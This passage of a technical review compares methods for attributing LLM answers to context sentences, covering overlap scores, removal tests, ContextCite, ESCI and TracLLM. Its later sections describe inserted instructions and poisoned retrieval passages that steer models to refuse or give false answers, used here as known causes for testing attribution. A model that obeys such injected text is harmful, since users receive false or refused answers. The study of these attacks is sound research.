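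Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, found something close to this last case inside individual models. Their method looks for an attention head whose attention falls mainly on the part of the context containing the answer. For each new answer, it selects the sentences that receive the most attention from that head, and doesn't use masks to score the answer.

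To find the head, they built two sets of altered contexts from 1,000 factual questions. In one set, they replaced the true answer with a similar one, for example changing "Seattle" to "New York" in a passage about the Space Needle. A model that answered "New York" must have taken the answer from the context. In the other set, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, so that the model would answer from its training instead.

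The head chosen with the first set also worked on questions from existing datasets. On a single-hop version of HotpotQA, Basu and colleagues report an F1 about 20% higher than the alternatives, which included asking the model for its source, measuring sentence similarity and using gradients. But when the models answered from training rather than from the context, the same head still attended strongly to where the answer had been in the context.

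An attribution based on this head could therefore agree with the annotations even on questions that the model answered from memory. This shows that in real models, and not only in a constructed example, an attribution can agree well with annotated evidence while its causal claim is wrong. Masking methods don't necessarily make the same error, since they test whether hiding the passage changes the answer's probability.

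### Comparing results across studies

Few of these figures can be compared directly. RoPE-LIME's F1 of 0.694 for contexts of 12 or more sentences is higher than CAMAB's 0.607, but RoPE-LIME's contexts had around 13 sentences and CAMAB's had up to 40. Picking two sentences at random from 13, when two are gold, gives an expected F1 of 0.15, while random scores had an F1 of 0.058 in CAMAB's test.

AUROC has the same chance level in both studies, and it reverses the order, with CAMAB scoring 0.855 and RoPE-LIME 0.815. This comparison is also unreliable, because AUROC depends on how easily non-gold sentences can be told apart from gold ones, and the two studies probably used different kinds of non-gold sentences. If Picov and Goru kept only the gold paragraphs, all their candidate sentences were on topic, whereas most of Pan and colleagues' candidates came from distractor paragraphs.

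CAMAB and AttriBoT are a closer match because both studies score sentences from full HotpotQA contexts and use average precision. The remaining differences are the models explained and Pan and colleagues' exclusion of contexts longer than 40 sentences, which removes many since the dataset's contexts average about 41. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same answers from the same model, with the same number of queries.

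The MMLU results can't be compared with the HotpotQA figures, because their sources are words in a question and the researchers supplied the labels. The single-hop F1 from Basu and colleagues isn't comparable either, since finding one sentence that contains the answer is easier than finding two that lead to it. Comparisons within each study are more informative: Sparse-K against leave-one-out masks, CAMAB against SHAP, and exact leave-one-out against its approximations.

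### Evidence F1 and readers' judgements

Even if overlap with annotations is an uncertain guide to what a model used, it might still show whether an explanation is useful to a reader. Schuff and colleagues tested this with ten question-answering systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard. These systems predict an answer and select supporting sentences as part of the same task, so their selections are not masking explanations. The leaderboard scores the selections against the gold sentences using the same F1.

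The study also included five artificial systems built from the dataset's labels, which combined correct or random answers with gold sentences, random sentences or the entire context. Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 crowdworkers, five for each system. Each worker saw 25 questions with one system's answers and selected sentences. For every question, they rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them judge this, and whether it helped them understand how the system reached the answer. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

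Schuff and colleagues compared these ratings with the automatic scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank everything in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the accuracy of the answer and the selected sentences. Joint F1 correlated moderately with how well the explanation helped people understand the system.

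A factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, gave a similar result. It grouped the scores for answer accuracy with people's ratings of whether the answer was correct. The scores for selected sentences, including evidence F1, formed a second group with no human ratings. People's ratings of the explanations were in a third group, along with joint precision and joint recall.

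The artificial systems show both what evidence F1 can detect and what it misses:

| Answers shown | Sentences shown | Usability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gold | 83.3 |
| Correct | Entire context | 85.8 |
| Correct | Random | 15.8 |
| Random | Gold | 20.8 |
| Random | Random | 23.3 |

Readers found correct answers almost useless when they were shown with random sentences, so a very low F1 can indicate a real problem. But showing the whole context also gives a low F1, because most of its sentences aren't gold. Readers rated that system about as usable as the one showing gold answers and only gold sentences, even though its joint F1 was 0.12 compared with 1.00. The small difference in usability could easily be chance, since each system had only five raters.

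However, readers took nearly twice as long per question with the entire context as with the gold sentences alone. The more usable explanation can therefore be the slower one to use, and a single overlap score doesn't capture that trade-off. Seven of the ten real systems also had higher usability ratings than the gold labels, which suggests that the sentences an annotator considers sufficient are not always the ones a reader finds most helpful.

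Schuff and colleagues cite similar findings for explanations written as text. In one study of questions about images, the best of ten automatic scores had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with people's ratings. In another study, of explanations for a type of probability model, the best of 11 automatic scores reached 0.39, while two different human ratings had a correlation of 0.82. These automatic scores compare wording, whereas evidence F1 compares selected sentences, so the findings apply to F1 only indirectly.

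The relationship may also change once developers optimise for the score. Schuff and colleagues divided the leaderboard submissions into overlapping 12-month periods and found that the correlation between joint F1 and human ratings fell over time, in some cases from moderately positive to negative. They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people target it. But the data cover only ten real systems over about three years, so each period contains few systems and one unusual submission could change the trend.

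## Results of removing or keeping the attributed text

A removal test checks an explanation by querying the model again. The researcher deletes the sentences that the explanation ranks highest, or deletes all the others, and measures the effect on the answer. Unlike overlap scores, which compare the explanation with labels that existed before the model answered, this test requires no gold evidence, so it also works on wrong answers such as "Chile".

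### Measuring the effect of removal

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two widely used measures in *ERASER*. Let p(C) be the probability of the answer with the full context C, and let S be the set of selected sources:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(C) - p(C \setminus S) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(C) - p(S)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the selected sources makes the answer lose support. Sufficiency is low if the selected sources alone support the answer about as well as the whole context does, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

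Suppose a model gives "Peru" these probabilities:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Peru" |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.90 |
| All except s1 and s4 | 0.02 |
| All except s4 and s6 | 0.04 |
| Only s1 and s4 | 0.85 |
| Only s4 and s6 | 0.40 |

An explanation that selects s1 and s4 has a comprehensiveness of 0.88 and a sufficiency of 0.05. One that selects s4 and s6 has a comprehensiveness of 0.86 and a sufficiency of 0.50. The comprehensiveness scores are close because removing s4 is enough to ruin the answer. The second explanation's higher sufficiency score shows that it left out something the model needed. But an explanation that selected all six sentences would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, so the comparison is fair only if both explanations select about the same amount of text.

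Cohen-Wang and colleagues fix the number of sources at k and measure the fall in log-probability:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k \text{ sources}, Q)$$

For k = 2, the drop is log(0.90/0.02) = 3.81 for s1 and s4, and log(0.90/0.04) = 3.11 for s4 and s6. The two explanations now look further apart because, on a log scale, halving a probability from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as much as halving it from 0.8 to 0.4.

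Leave-one-out always achieves the largest possible top-1 drop, because it scores each sentence by how much the log-probability falls when that sentence is removed.

The guarantee no longer holds at k = 2, because leave-one-out can rank two sentences that repeat the same fact below a sentence of minor importance. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate the problem with two soldiers who shoot a prisoner, where either shot would kill him. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so neither seems responsible until both are stopped. The paper demonstrates this for attention scores inside a model, not for sentences, but duplicate sentences have the same structure. Measuring the top-2 drop would expose the error, since a method that ranked both copies first would produce a much larger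 drop than leave-one-out.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the attribution scores instead of only the highest. The researcher draws m new random masks, adds up the scores of the sources that each mask keeps, and compares these sums with the measured probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z_i)\big\}_{i=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_j a_j z_{ij}\Big\}_{i=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here f(zᵢ) is the probability of the original answer under mask i, a_j is the attribution score of source j, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists have the same order. Suppose a method gives s4 a score of 3, s1 a score of 2 and the other sentences 0:

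| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of "Peru" |
|---|---|---|
| s1 and s4 | 5 | 0.85 |
| s4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| s1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| s6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The last two masks are in the wrong order, so LDS is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Swapping the first two instead would also give 0.8, although the difference between 0.85 and 0.60 matters far more than the difference between 0.02 and 0.03.

### ContextCite against its baselines

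Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with these two measures on answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 random validation examples from each of HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail, whose news articles the models summarised. They scored the context separately for each sentence of a response, measured the drops for k = 1, 3 and 5, and averaged over the sentences. ContextCite used 32, 64, 128 or 256 masks.

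ContextCite was compared mainly with four other methods: leave-one-out, the average attention on each source, the size of the gradient (how sensitive the answer's log-probability is to small changes in a source's embeddings), and the similarity in meaning between a source and the generated sentence. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed all four on every dataset and both models, and more masks could improve it further. Cohen-Wang and colleagues publish the scores as charts rather than tables. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, so ContextCite's lead over it can only come from the drops at larger k and from LDS.

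Attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so its success on one model is weak evidence that it explains another model's answers. The similarity result is more relevant to overlap scores. A similarity measure can find sentences that look like evidence without querying the model, but deleting the text it chose had less effect than deleting the text ContextCite chose.

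Further tests gave similar results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, though the test on Llama-3-70B used only 32 masks. ContextCite's scores also produced larger drops than Kernel SHAP's, especially with few masks. ContextCite was less accurate when the sources were single words than when they were sentences, as measured by LDS on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

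They also ran a test that keeps the attributed text. For 1,000 HotpotQA questions, they had Llama-3-8B answer again using only the documents that contained its top-scoring sentences. Average answer F1 was higher with the documents for the top 2 to 16 sentences than with the full context. They infer that the model sometimes identifies the right sentences but misinterprets them because of irrelevant text in the context. This test differs from sufficiency, which measures whether the kept text supports the original answer. If the shorter context changed the model's answer from "Chile" to the correct answer, "Peru", the change would count as a success under answer F1 but a failure under sufficiency.

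### A method that learns from past responses

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) reports both agreement and removal scores for the same methods. The paper's own method, ESCI, needs only the text of a model's responses and does not query the model when explaining an answer.

ESCI first trains an energy-based model, a network that gives each pair of prompt and response a number called its energy. Low energy means the response looks like one the language model would write for that prompt. The network learns to distinguish 20,000 real pairs from the language model from pairs whose response came from a person or another model, and from pairs that match part of one prompt with part of another response.

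A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences x_S behind a chosen response sentence y_T. It minimises

$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y_T) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where E is the energy and m is the list of selection weights. The first term favours sentences that fit y_T, the second discourages leaving such sentences behind, and the third keeps the selection small. During training, Rezaee and colleagues occasionally give the real language model only the selected sentences and correct the energy model with its new responses.

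The energy model learned to separate relevant text from irrelevant text on the same topic. In 500 examples that Gemini 2.5 Flash invented to test logical support, it gave lower energy to the supporting sentence than to a distractor 95.4% of the time. This shows that the energy model can detect supporting evidence, but not that it can identify what influenced the language model.

The removal tests use WikiBio, which Rezaee and colleagues adapted by turning the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies into short sentences, such as "The debutyear is 1993." Each prompt has about 15 sentences, and the model must write a biography from those facts alone. They compared ESCI with two versions of LIME, which mask whole sentences and use up to 1,000 masks per prompt. The probability-based version records the log-probability of the chosen response sentence. The text-only version has the model write a new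 biography for each mask and uses BERTScore to compare it with the chosen sentence. At 1,000 queries per prompt, LIME needs 20,000 queries for 20 prompts, as many as ESCI's initial training data contains.

### Agreement with string-matched facts

WikiBio has no annotated evidence, so Rezaee and colleagues built a substitute with string matching. They link a fact to a response sentence if the two share a distinctive name, number or date, or contain words with a spelling similarity of at least 0.75. Allowing inexact matches helps when a model garbles a fact, but it also links unrelated facts to the sentence. "1969" and "1999" share three of four characters, so a birth year can match the year of a championship. Rezaee and colleagues point out that these links, which are based on resemblance, do not establish which facts caused the model to write a sentence.

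Two methods are compared by checking whether the first method's top sentence is among the second method's leading sentences, which are those with at least the second-highest distinct score. With scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, two sentences lead. With scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the second-highest distinct score is 0, so all four lead and any choice counts as a match. Swapping the two methods can therefore change the result a lot.

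In the published table, probability-based LIME's top choice matches leave-one-out's leading choices 76.1% of the time, but matches string-matched facts only 16.8% of the time. The second figure conflicts with the tie rule. String matching gives every unlinked fact zero and every linked fact the same positive score, so all the linked facts should tie for the lead and every method should score 100%. The table has values at or near 100% for string matching, but they are in its row instead of its column. The most likely explanation is that the rows and columns are swapped.

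If so, the 16.8% is how often LIME's leading choices included string matching's top choice, which was picked arbitrarily from tied facts. A sentence picked at random from 15 would be one of two leading choices 13% of the time, so the 16.8% would be almost no evidence of whether LIME finds the string-matched facts.

The other agreement measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), supports this reading. It divides the reference score of the item a method ranks r-th by log₂(r + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the highest possible total. If s1 and s4 are equally relevant references, a method that ranks s4 first and s1 fourth gets (1 + 0.43)/(1 + 0.63), or 0.88. String matching and probability-based LIME have an nDCG of 0.930, which would be surprising if they usually disagreed about the most important fact.

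The 76.1% is less sensitive to a swap, because the reverse comparison gives 63.1%. LIME and leave-one-out seem to favour the same facts, but both score a fact by how deleting it changes the same log-probability, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right.

### Removal scores for the same explanations

Rezaee and colleagues reverse the ERASER convention and score how much of the chosen response sentence remains. A good explanation has a high score when the model is given only the selected facts and a low score when it is given only the others. The gap is the first score minus the second.

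Rezaee and colleagues measure the original sentence's survival in three ways. The main one, entailment, uses a separate model to judge whether the new biography implies the original sentence. The second is the cosine similarity between the original sentence and the closest new one. The third is the original sentence's log-likelihood, on a scale where an empty prompt gives 0 and the full prompt gives 1. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include two language models, one of them Llama itself, that they asked to rate each fact's importance.

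| Method | Entailment, selected facts kept | Entailment, selected facts removed | Entailment gap | Cosine gap | Log-likelihood gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.625 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama, rating its own prompt | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
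| String matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Text-only LIME has the largest entailment gap in this comparison, ahead of probability-based LIME (0.149) and leave-one-out (0.123), and access to probabilities adds little. Rezaee and colleagues' claim that ESCI does better than a model's explanation of its own output is true for Llama but not for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's entailment gap was 0.289 when it rated its own prompts, compared with 0.228 for ESCI.

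String matching ranks first by log-likelihood and second to last by entailment. If its labels had been used as gold evidence, a removal test could have supported or contradicted them, depending on how it measured whether the answer survived. Log-likelihood depends on exact wording, and the model needs the linked fact to reproduce a date such as "June 1". Entailment is supposed to accept any wording with the same meaning.

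The entailment scores can be misleading, though, because Rezaee and colleagues discard the judging model's "neutral" option, which is for text that neither implies nor contradicts a statement. Suppose a new biography omits the birth date, and the model's raw scores are 5 for neutral, 0.2 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. With all three options, the probability of entailment is under 1%. Without the neutral option, it becomes 55%, so the biography appears to partly support a birth date it doesn't mention.

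This may explain an odd result for two attention-based methods on Gemma. The rule selects every sentence with a positive score, and attention weights are always positive, so removing the selected sentences should leave little or nothing of the prompt. Yet both methods have an entailment score of 0.859 after removal. A biography written from an empty prompt would be very unlikely to support the original sentence that well.

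Do agreement and removal rank the methods in the same order? The question has two possible answers for the methods that use probabilities:

| Method | Leading choices matched | nDCG | Entailment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based LIME | 0.168 | 0.930 | 0.149 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.128 | 0.864 | 0.123 |
| ESCI | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.108 |

The first two numeric columns compare each method with string matching. The order by nDCG is the same as in the removal test. ESCI is far ahead by leading choices, although it has the smallest gap. Only the leading-choice figures conflict with the tie rule, so the nDCG comparison deserves more weight.

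For the six text-only methods (ESCI, LIME and four language models as raters), nDCG and the entailment gap put 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order. If the nDCG table also has its rows and columns swapped, they agree on 11 pairs, which could easily happen by chance with so few methods. Some agreement is also easier to get on WikiBio than on multi-hop questions, because the WikiBio task consists of copying facts, and the fact resembling a sentence is often the one the model used.

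### Controlling how much text remains

The random baseline's gap in these results may be negative only because it selected few facts, rather than because its choices were poor. Suppose a response sentence depends on one of 15 facts, and a method selects three at random. The necessary fact is present 20% of the time when the model is given only the selection, and 80% of the time when it is given only the rest, so the expected gap is −0.6. Selecting 12 facts at random would give +0.6, far above every entailment gap in the table. A gap of zero is therefore the chance level only if the selection contains half the text, and Rezaee and colleagues do not equalise the number of selected sentences.

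Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found the same problem in Soft-NC and Soft-NS. These are softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for scores between 0 and 1. Instead of deleting the top words, they set each word's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depends on its score. Soft-NS keeps a word with a score of 0.9 in 90% of samples, and Soft-NC keeps it in 10%. The measures are

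$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

where each D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both measures.

The expected share of words that Soft-NS keeps equals the average score, so a method can do better by giving every word a higher score. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, kept 20 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.087. Random scores beat every established method in that comparison and lost only to Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words.

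Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose method A scores four words 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, while method B scores them 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Both rank the words the same way, but A keeps 27% of the words on average and B keeps 45%. With π = 0.45, the exponent α is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so both methods end up with B's scores. Any difference between their original results came from how much text they kept.

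Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve. With the correction, random scores have the lowest Soft-NS on the IMDb reviews for both models. The corrected Soft-NC is harder to interpret because some established methods still average below random scores on each model. Grad-ELLM has the highest average on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on BoolQ, and plain attention averages higher on the other four datasets.

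For sentence-level explanations, researchers can control the amount of text more simply by removing or keeping the same number of tokens for every method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did roughly this when they measured deletions of up to 20% of the tokens. Counting tokens is safer than counting sentences because a method that tends to select long sentences would otherwise remove more text.

### Unfamiliar inputs

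Removal tests assume that the answer's probability falls because information is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal objected in 2021 that it could also fall because the remaining text is unusual. Models learn from ordinary text, and a review with half its words missing is unlike most of what they were trained on. Huang and Chan argue that a model's predictions for such corrupted inputs may not follow the reasoning it used for the original, so the test may measure how the model handles corrupted text.

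One reply is to remove larger units. Rezaee and colleagues mask sentences instead of words because deleting single words breaks the syntax. With one of the six film sentences removed, the other five still form a normal passage. Experiments by Liao and colleagues also suggest that deletion alone does limited harm on multi-hop questions, since removing distractors changed answer F1 far less than removing the gold evidence did. Deleting a similar amount of unselected text is useful in any removal test, because it shows how much of the effect comes from deletion itself. This comparison doesn't rule out damage specific to the selected sentences, such as a pronoun losing its antecedent.

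Soft-NC and Soft-NS are another way to address this problem, but it is doubtful that they solve it. They avoid a sharp division between kept and deleted words, but an embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any word. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

A third approach limits the size of the change. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the embedding of one word at a time. For each word, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted next word unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each word in turn and scores that word by how much the probability of the prediction falls. In "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the model should always predict "basketball", but with less confidence when the noise is added to an important word.

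Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on six models, using the sum of Soft-NS and Soft-NC. They report the logarithm of the ratio between each result and the result for random scores, so random scores have a value of 0. On simple factual prompts like the one about LeBron James, Noiser averaged 1.81, compared with 0.46 for occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time, and 0.44 for LIME. On a second dataset of sentences with a distracting remark in the middle, LIME did worse than random on three of the six models.

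These results don't settle the objection. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did not control the amount of text retained, so part of Noiser's lead could come from the general level of its scores. Adding small noise also shows only which words the prediction is sensitive to, not what the model would have output without them. Deleting s4 is a more direct test of whether the sentence was necessary for the answer, even if the input becomes less natural.

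Researchers could also train the model on partly masked inputs so that such inputs are no longer unusual for it. But the trained model might use its context differently. If it did, the explanation would no longer describe the model that wrote the original answer.

### When the test repeats the method

ContextCite learns from deleting sentences and recording the probability of the answer, which is also how the removal tests work. This gives it an advantage in those tests over attention or similarity, which use no deletions.

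Whether this is a flaw depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If influence is defined as the effect of deleting a sentence, the test measures how well a few masks estimate that effect, and it is reasonable that a method designed for this does well. But the test cannot show that deletion was the right intervention. If deleting s1 leaves a pronoun in s4 without its antecedent, s1's score will include the effect of the missing antecedent, and the removal test will confirm that score because it removes the same antecedent.

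Of the two measures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, LDS is more circular because it draws its masks the same way ContextCite does, hiding each sentence with 50% probability. The top-k drop hides at most five sentences, which leaves about 37 of 42 in place on HotpotQA. ContextCite almost never fits its surrogate to contexts with so few sentences hidden, so its success on the top-k drop shows that its scores carry over to such contexts.

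Rezaee and colleagues took some precautions against circularity. They used only entailment to compare the methods that need access to probabilities or internal values, since several of those methods already use the answer's log-likelihood. They also fitted text-only LIME with BERTScore instead of the cosine similarity used in the tests. This separates fitting from testing only partly, because BERTScore also compares embeddings, and LIME's largest advantage over ESCI and Gemini is on the two measures that depend most on wording. ESCI has a similar advantage, because the first two terms of its training objective reward a difference between the selected text and the rest. The gap makes the same comparison using the real model's response instead of energy.

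Setting aside some masks before fitting the scores is a partial remedy. These held-out masks show whether the surrogate has merely fitted noise in its 32 measurements. They can also show that sentences interact in ways a sum of scores cannot describe. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such interactions when many sentences contain the same information. However, because the held-out masks also use deletion, they cannot show an error that deletion causes every time.

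Attribution scores can predict random removals fairly well, and so get a good LDS on held-out masks, without showing whether the model combined two facts or had two copies of one. In the earlier example with sentences A and B, each sentence has a score of 0.5 whether the answer needs both or either is enough. The predicted sums for the four masks are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The measured values are 1, 0, 0 and 0 when the answer needs both, and 1, 1, 1 and 0 when either is enough. With ties given their average rank, the rank correlation is 0.82 in both cases.

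Changing the replacement rule between scoring and testing addresses the shared error more directly. A researcher can compute the scores by deletion and test them with a placeholder, or with fluent replacement text like LIME-LLM's. Noiser partly does this, since it computes scores by adding noise and tests them by setting embeddings to zero. It still beat occlusion, which hides text in a way closer to the test, but the comparison is uncertain because the amount of retained text was not controlled.

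Each replacement rule has its own side effects, so agreement between rules is more informative than a high score under one. If s4 ranks first whether sentences are deleted, replaced with a neutral placeholder or rewritten, its rank probably doesn't come from a broken pronoun or an odd gap in the text. If s1 ranks second under deletion but near the bottom when a placeholder keeps the pronoun's antecedent clear, its high rank is a side effect of deletion. Where the ranks differ for no visible reason, the removal tests alone cannot show which rule better explains the original answer.

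## Results where the text that caused the answer is known

Researchers can settle some of these disagreements by creating a known cause for the model's answer. They insert or change a piece of text, confirm that the answer changes with it, and then check whether an explanation ranks that text first.

Suppose someone adds a seventh sentence, s7, to the film context, instructing the model to answer "Norway". The model answers "Norway" with s7 and "Peru" without it, so s7 caused the answer and an accurate explanation should rank it first. But s7 contains no evidence about anyone's birthplace, so an annotator marking support for the correct answer would still choose s1 and s4. The causal label for s7 comes from comparing the model's answers, whereas a support label comes from a person or program reading the text.

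### Inserted instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text into articles to override a model's normal response, for example by making it refuse a request or state something false. They report that ContextCite ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time. Their appendix gives separate results for three sets of cases:

| Model and inserted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
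|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, found by automated search | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, found by automated search | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

The headline figure seems to combine all 133 cases, more than two thirds of which come from Llama-3-8B. ContextCite did somewhat worse on Phi-3-mini, though each set is small. The second set is also unusual because the automated search succeeded on only about 2% of the 1,000 articles Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried.

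Some of the recorded failures may be labeling errors. In one, the inserted text was an instruction for Phi-3-mini to mention a different form of pool in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The answer still came mostly from the article, so ranking a sentence from the article first was arguably correct.

In another case, the inserted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York. ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused to discuss the article even without the inserted text, so ContextCite was probably right. The case counted as a failure because the researchers had assumed the inserted text caused the refusal.

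### Searching long contexts with TracLLM

Wang and colleagues ran larger tests of this kind on TracLLM, which looks for the K texts that contributed most to an answer. It splits the context into a few groups, scores them, and keeps the K highest-scoring. It then splits each of those in half and scores the halves, repeating this until every remaining group is a single text. With K = 5 and 112 passages, it would start with eight groups of 14, keep five, and split those into ten groups of seven.

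TracLLM runs this search with three kinds of score: a group's effect when presented alone, its leave-one-out score, and a modified Shapley value. Each search returns its own K texts. After doubling the leave-one-out scores, TracLLM gives each text its highest score from any search. The modified Shapley value averages only the largest 20% of the changes recorded as a group joins others in random orders. If an answer needs two facts, adding one has an effect only when the other is already present, and an ordinary average dilutes that effect. In one setting, this modification raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90.

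In the first set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction at five random places in each of 100 long MuSiQue documents. The instruction told Llama-3.1-8B to give a chosen wrong answer. The sources were 100-word passages, and each method had to pick five. In the second set, each context contained 50 passages retrieved for a HotpotQA question from a collection to which the researchers had added five passages supporting a false answer.

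| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | HotpotQA precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LIME/ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

TracLLM's recall of 0.77 on MuSiQue understates how well it did, because no method limited to five choices could have found every correct passage. Its precision implies that it found about 4.7 correct passages per document. Dividing that by the recall gives about six correct passages per document, presumably because some instructions ran across two passages.

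The repeated instructions also disadvantage the LIME-style method. If each of five interchangeable copies has a 50% chance of staying, only one mask in 32 removes all five, or about 16 in 500. In an ideal case where any one copy is enough for the answer, the surrogate gives each copy a coefficient 1/16 as large as it would give the only copy. Leave-one-out does much worse because removing one copy leaves four others. ContextCite probably did better in its own tests partly because there was only one inserted text to find.

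The results of two simpler methods show that this test requires little sophisticated attribution. Presenting each passage alone matched TracLLM on MuSiQue and took about four seconds per answer, compared with about 400. Ranking passages by their similarity in meaning to the answer, without querying the explained model, had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, about the same as LIME. Because the inserted text contained the wrong answer, a method could partly recognise it from its wording, so a good score does not prove that the method measured influence, even when the cause is verified.

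The HotpotQA labels are less certain. In a version with three added passages, Llama-3.1-8B gave the chosen false answer on 68% of questions, but it also did so on 17% with no added passages. If those 17% are among the 68%, the model would have given a quarter of these false answers without the added passages. Removing the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest reduced the rate from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% with no added passages.

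Wang and colleagues also tested a case closer to multi-hop reasoning, in which the answer depended on two inserted texts together. One contained a phrase, and the other was an instruction to output the phrase described in the first. With GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM had a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.14 for presenting each text alone. Its precision of 0.43 is about as high as possible when a method must choose five texts and only two are correct. In a second version, built around a false fact, recall was 0.91 for TracLLM and 0.36 for presenting each text alone. The comparison omitted LIME, ContextCite and leave-one-out, so it does not show whether ordinary masking would have found both texts.

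A further test used invented opinions, such as a claim about the secret ingredients of a perfect pizza, which a model could not have learned as facts. The test scattered three such statements through a 10,000-word context. TracLLM's recall was 0.96, and removing the five passages it chose reduced the model's accuracy from 73% to zero. However, the answers only listed the contents of the three statements, so the model did not have to use one statement to interpret another.

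### Changing facts in HotpotQA

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) changed ordinary facts rather than inserting an instruction, which is an unusual kind of cause. They used 50 yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. One asks whether two astronauts are both from Germany, and its passages describe one as French and the other as German. By putting either word in either place, they made four versions of each question, including the original, for a total of 200.

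A model that compares the two nationalities should change its answer when both astronauts become German. Ye and colleagues concluded that the model was not comparing the nationalities if it gave the same answer to all four versions. Their model, a version of RoBERTa trained on HotpotQA, changed its answer on only about half of the 50 questions. The larger group, whether changed or unchanged, contained 52% of them, so the answer changed on either 24 or 26.

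In one example, the passages describe two films as documentaries, and the model correctly answers that both are. It still answers "yes" when the passages are changed to describe one or both films as romances. Integrated gradients, a method based on the model's sensitivity to its input, gave high scores to both uses of "documentary". An annotator would probably mark those words too, so the explanation would have scored well for agreement with annotators, even though the model's answers to the changed passages contradict it.

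Ye and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores for the original question could predict which answers would change. They added up the scores of the words they had altered and predicted a change if the total was above a threshold.

| Method | Best accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the larger group | 52% | none |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 64% | 0.498 |
| LIME | 72% | 0.736 |
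| SHAP | 72% | 0.705 |
| Integrated gradients | 72% | 0.752 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84% | 0.879 |

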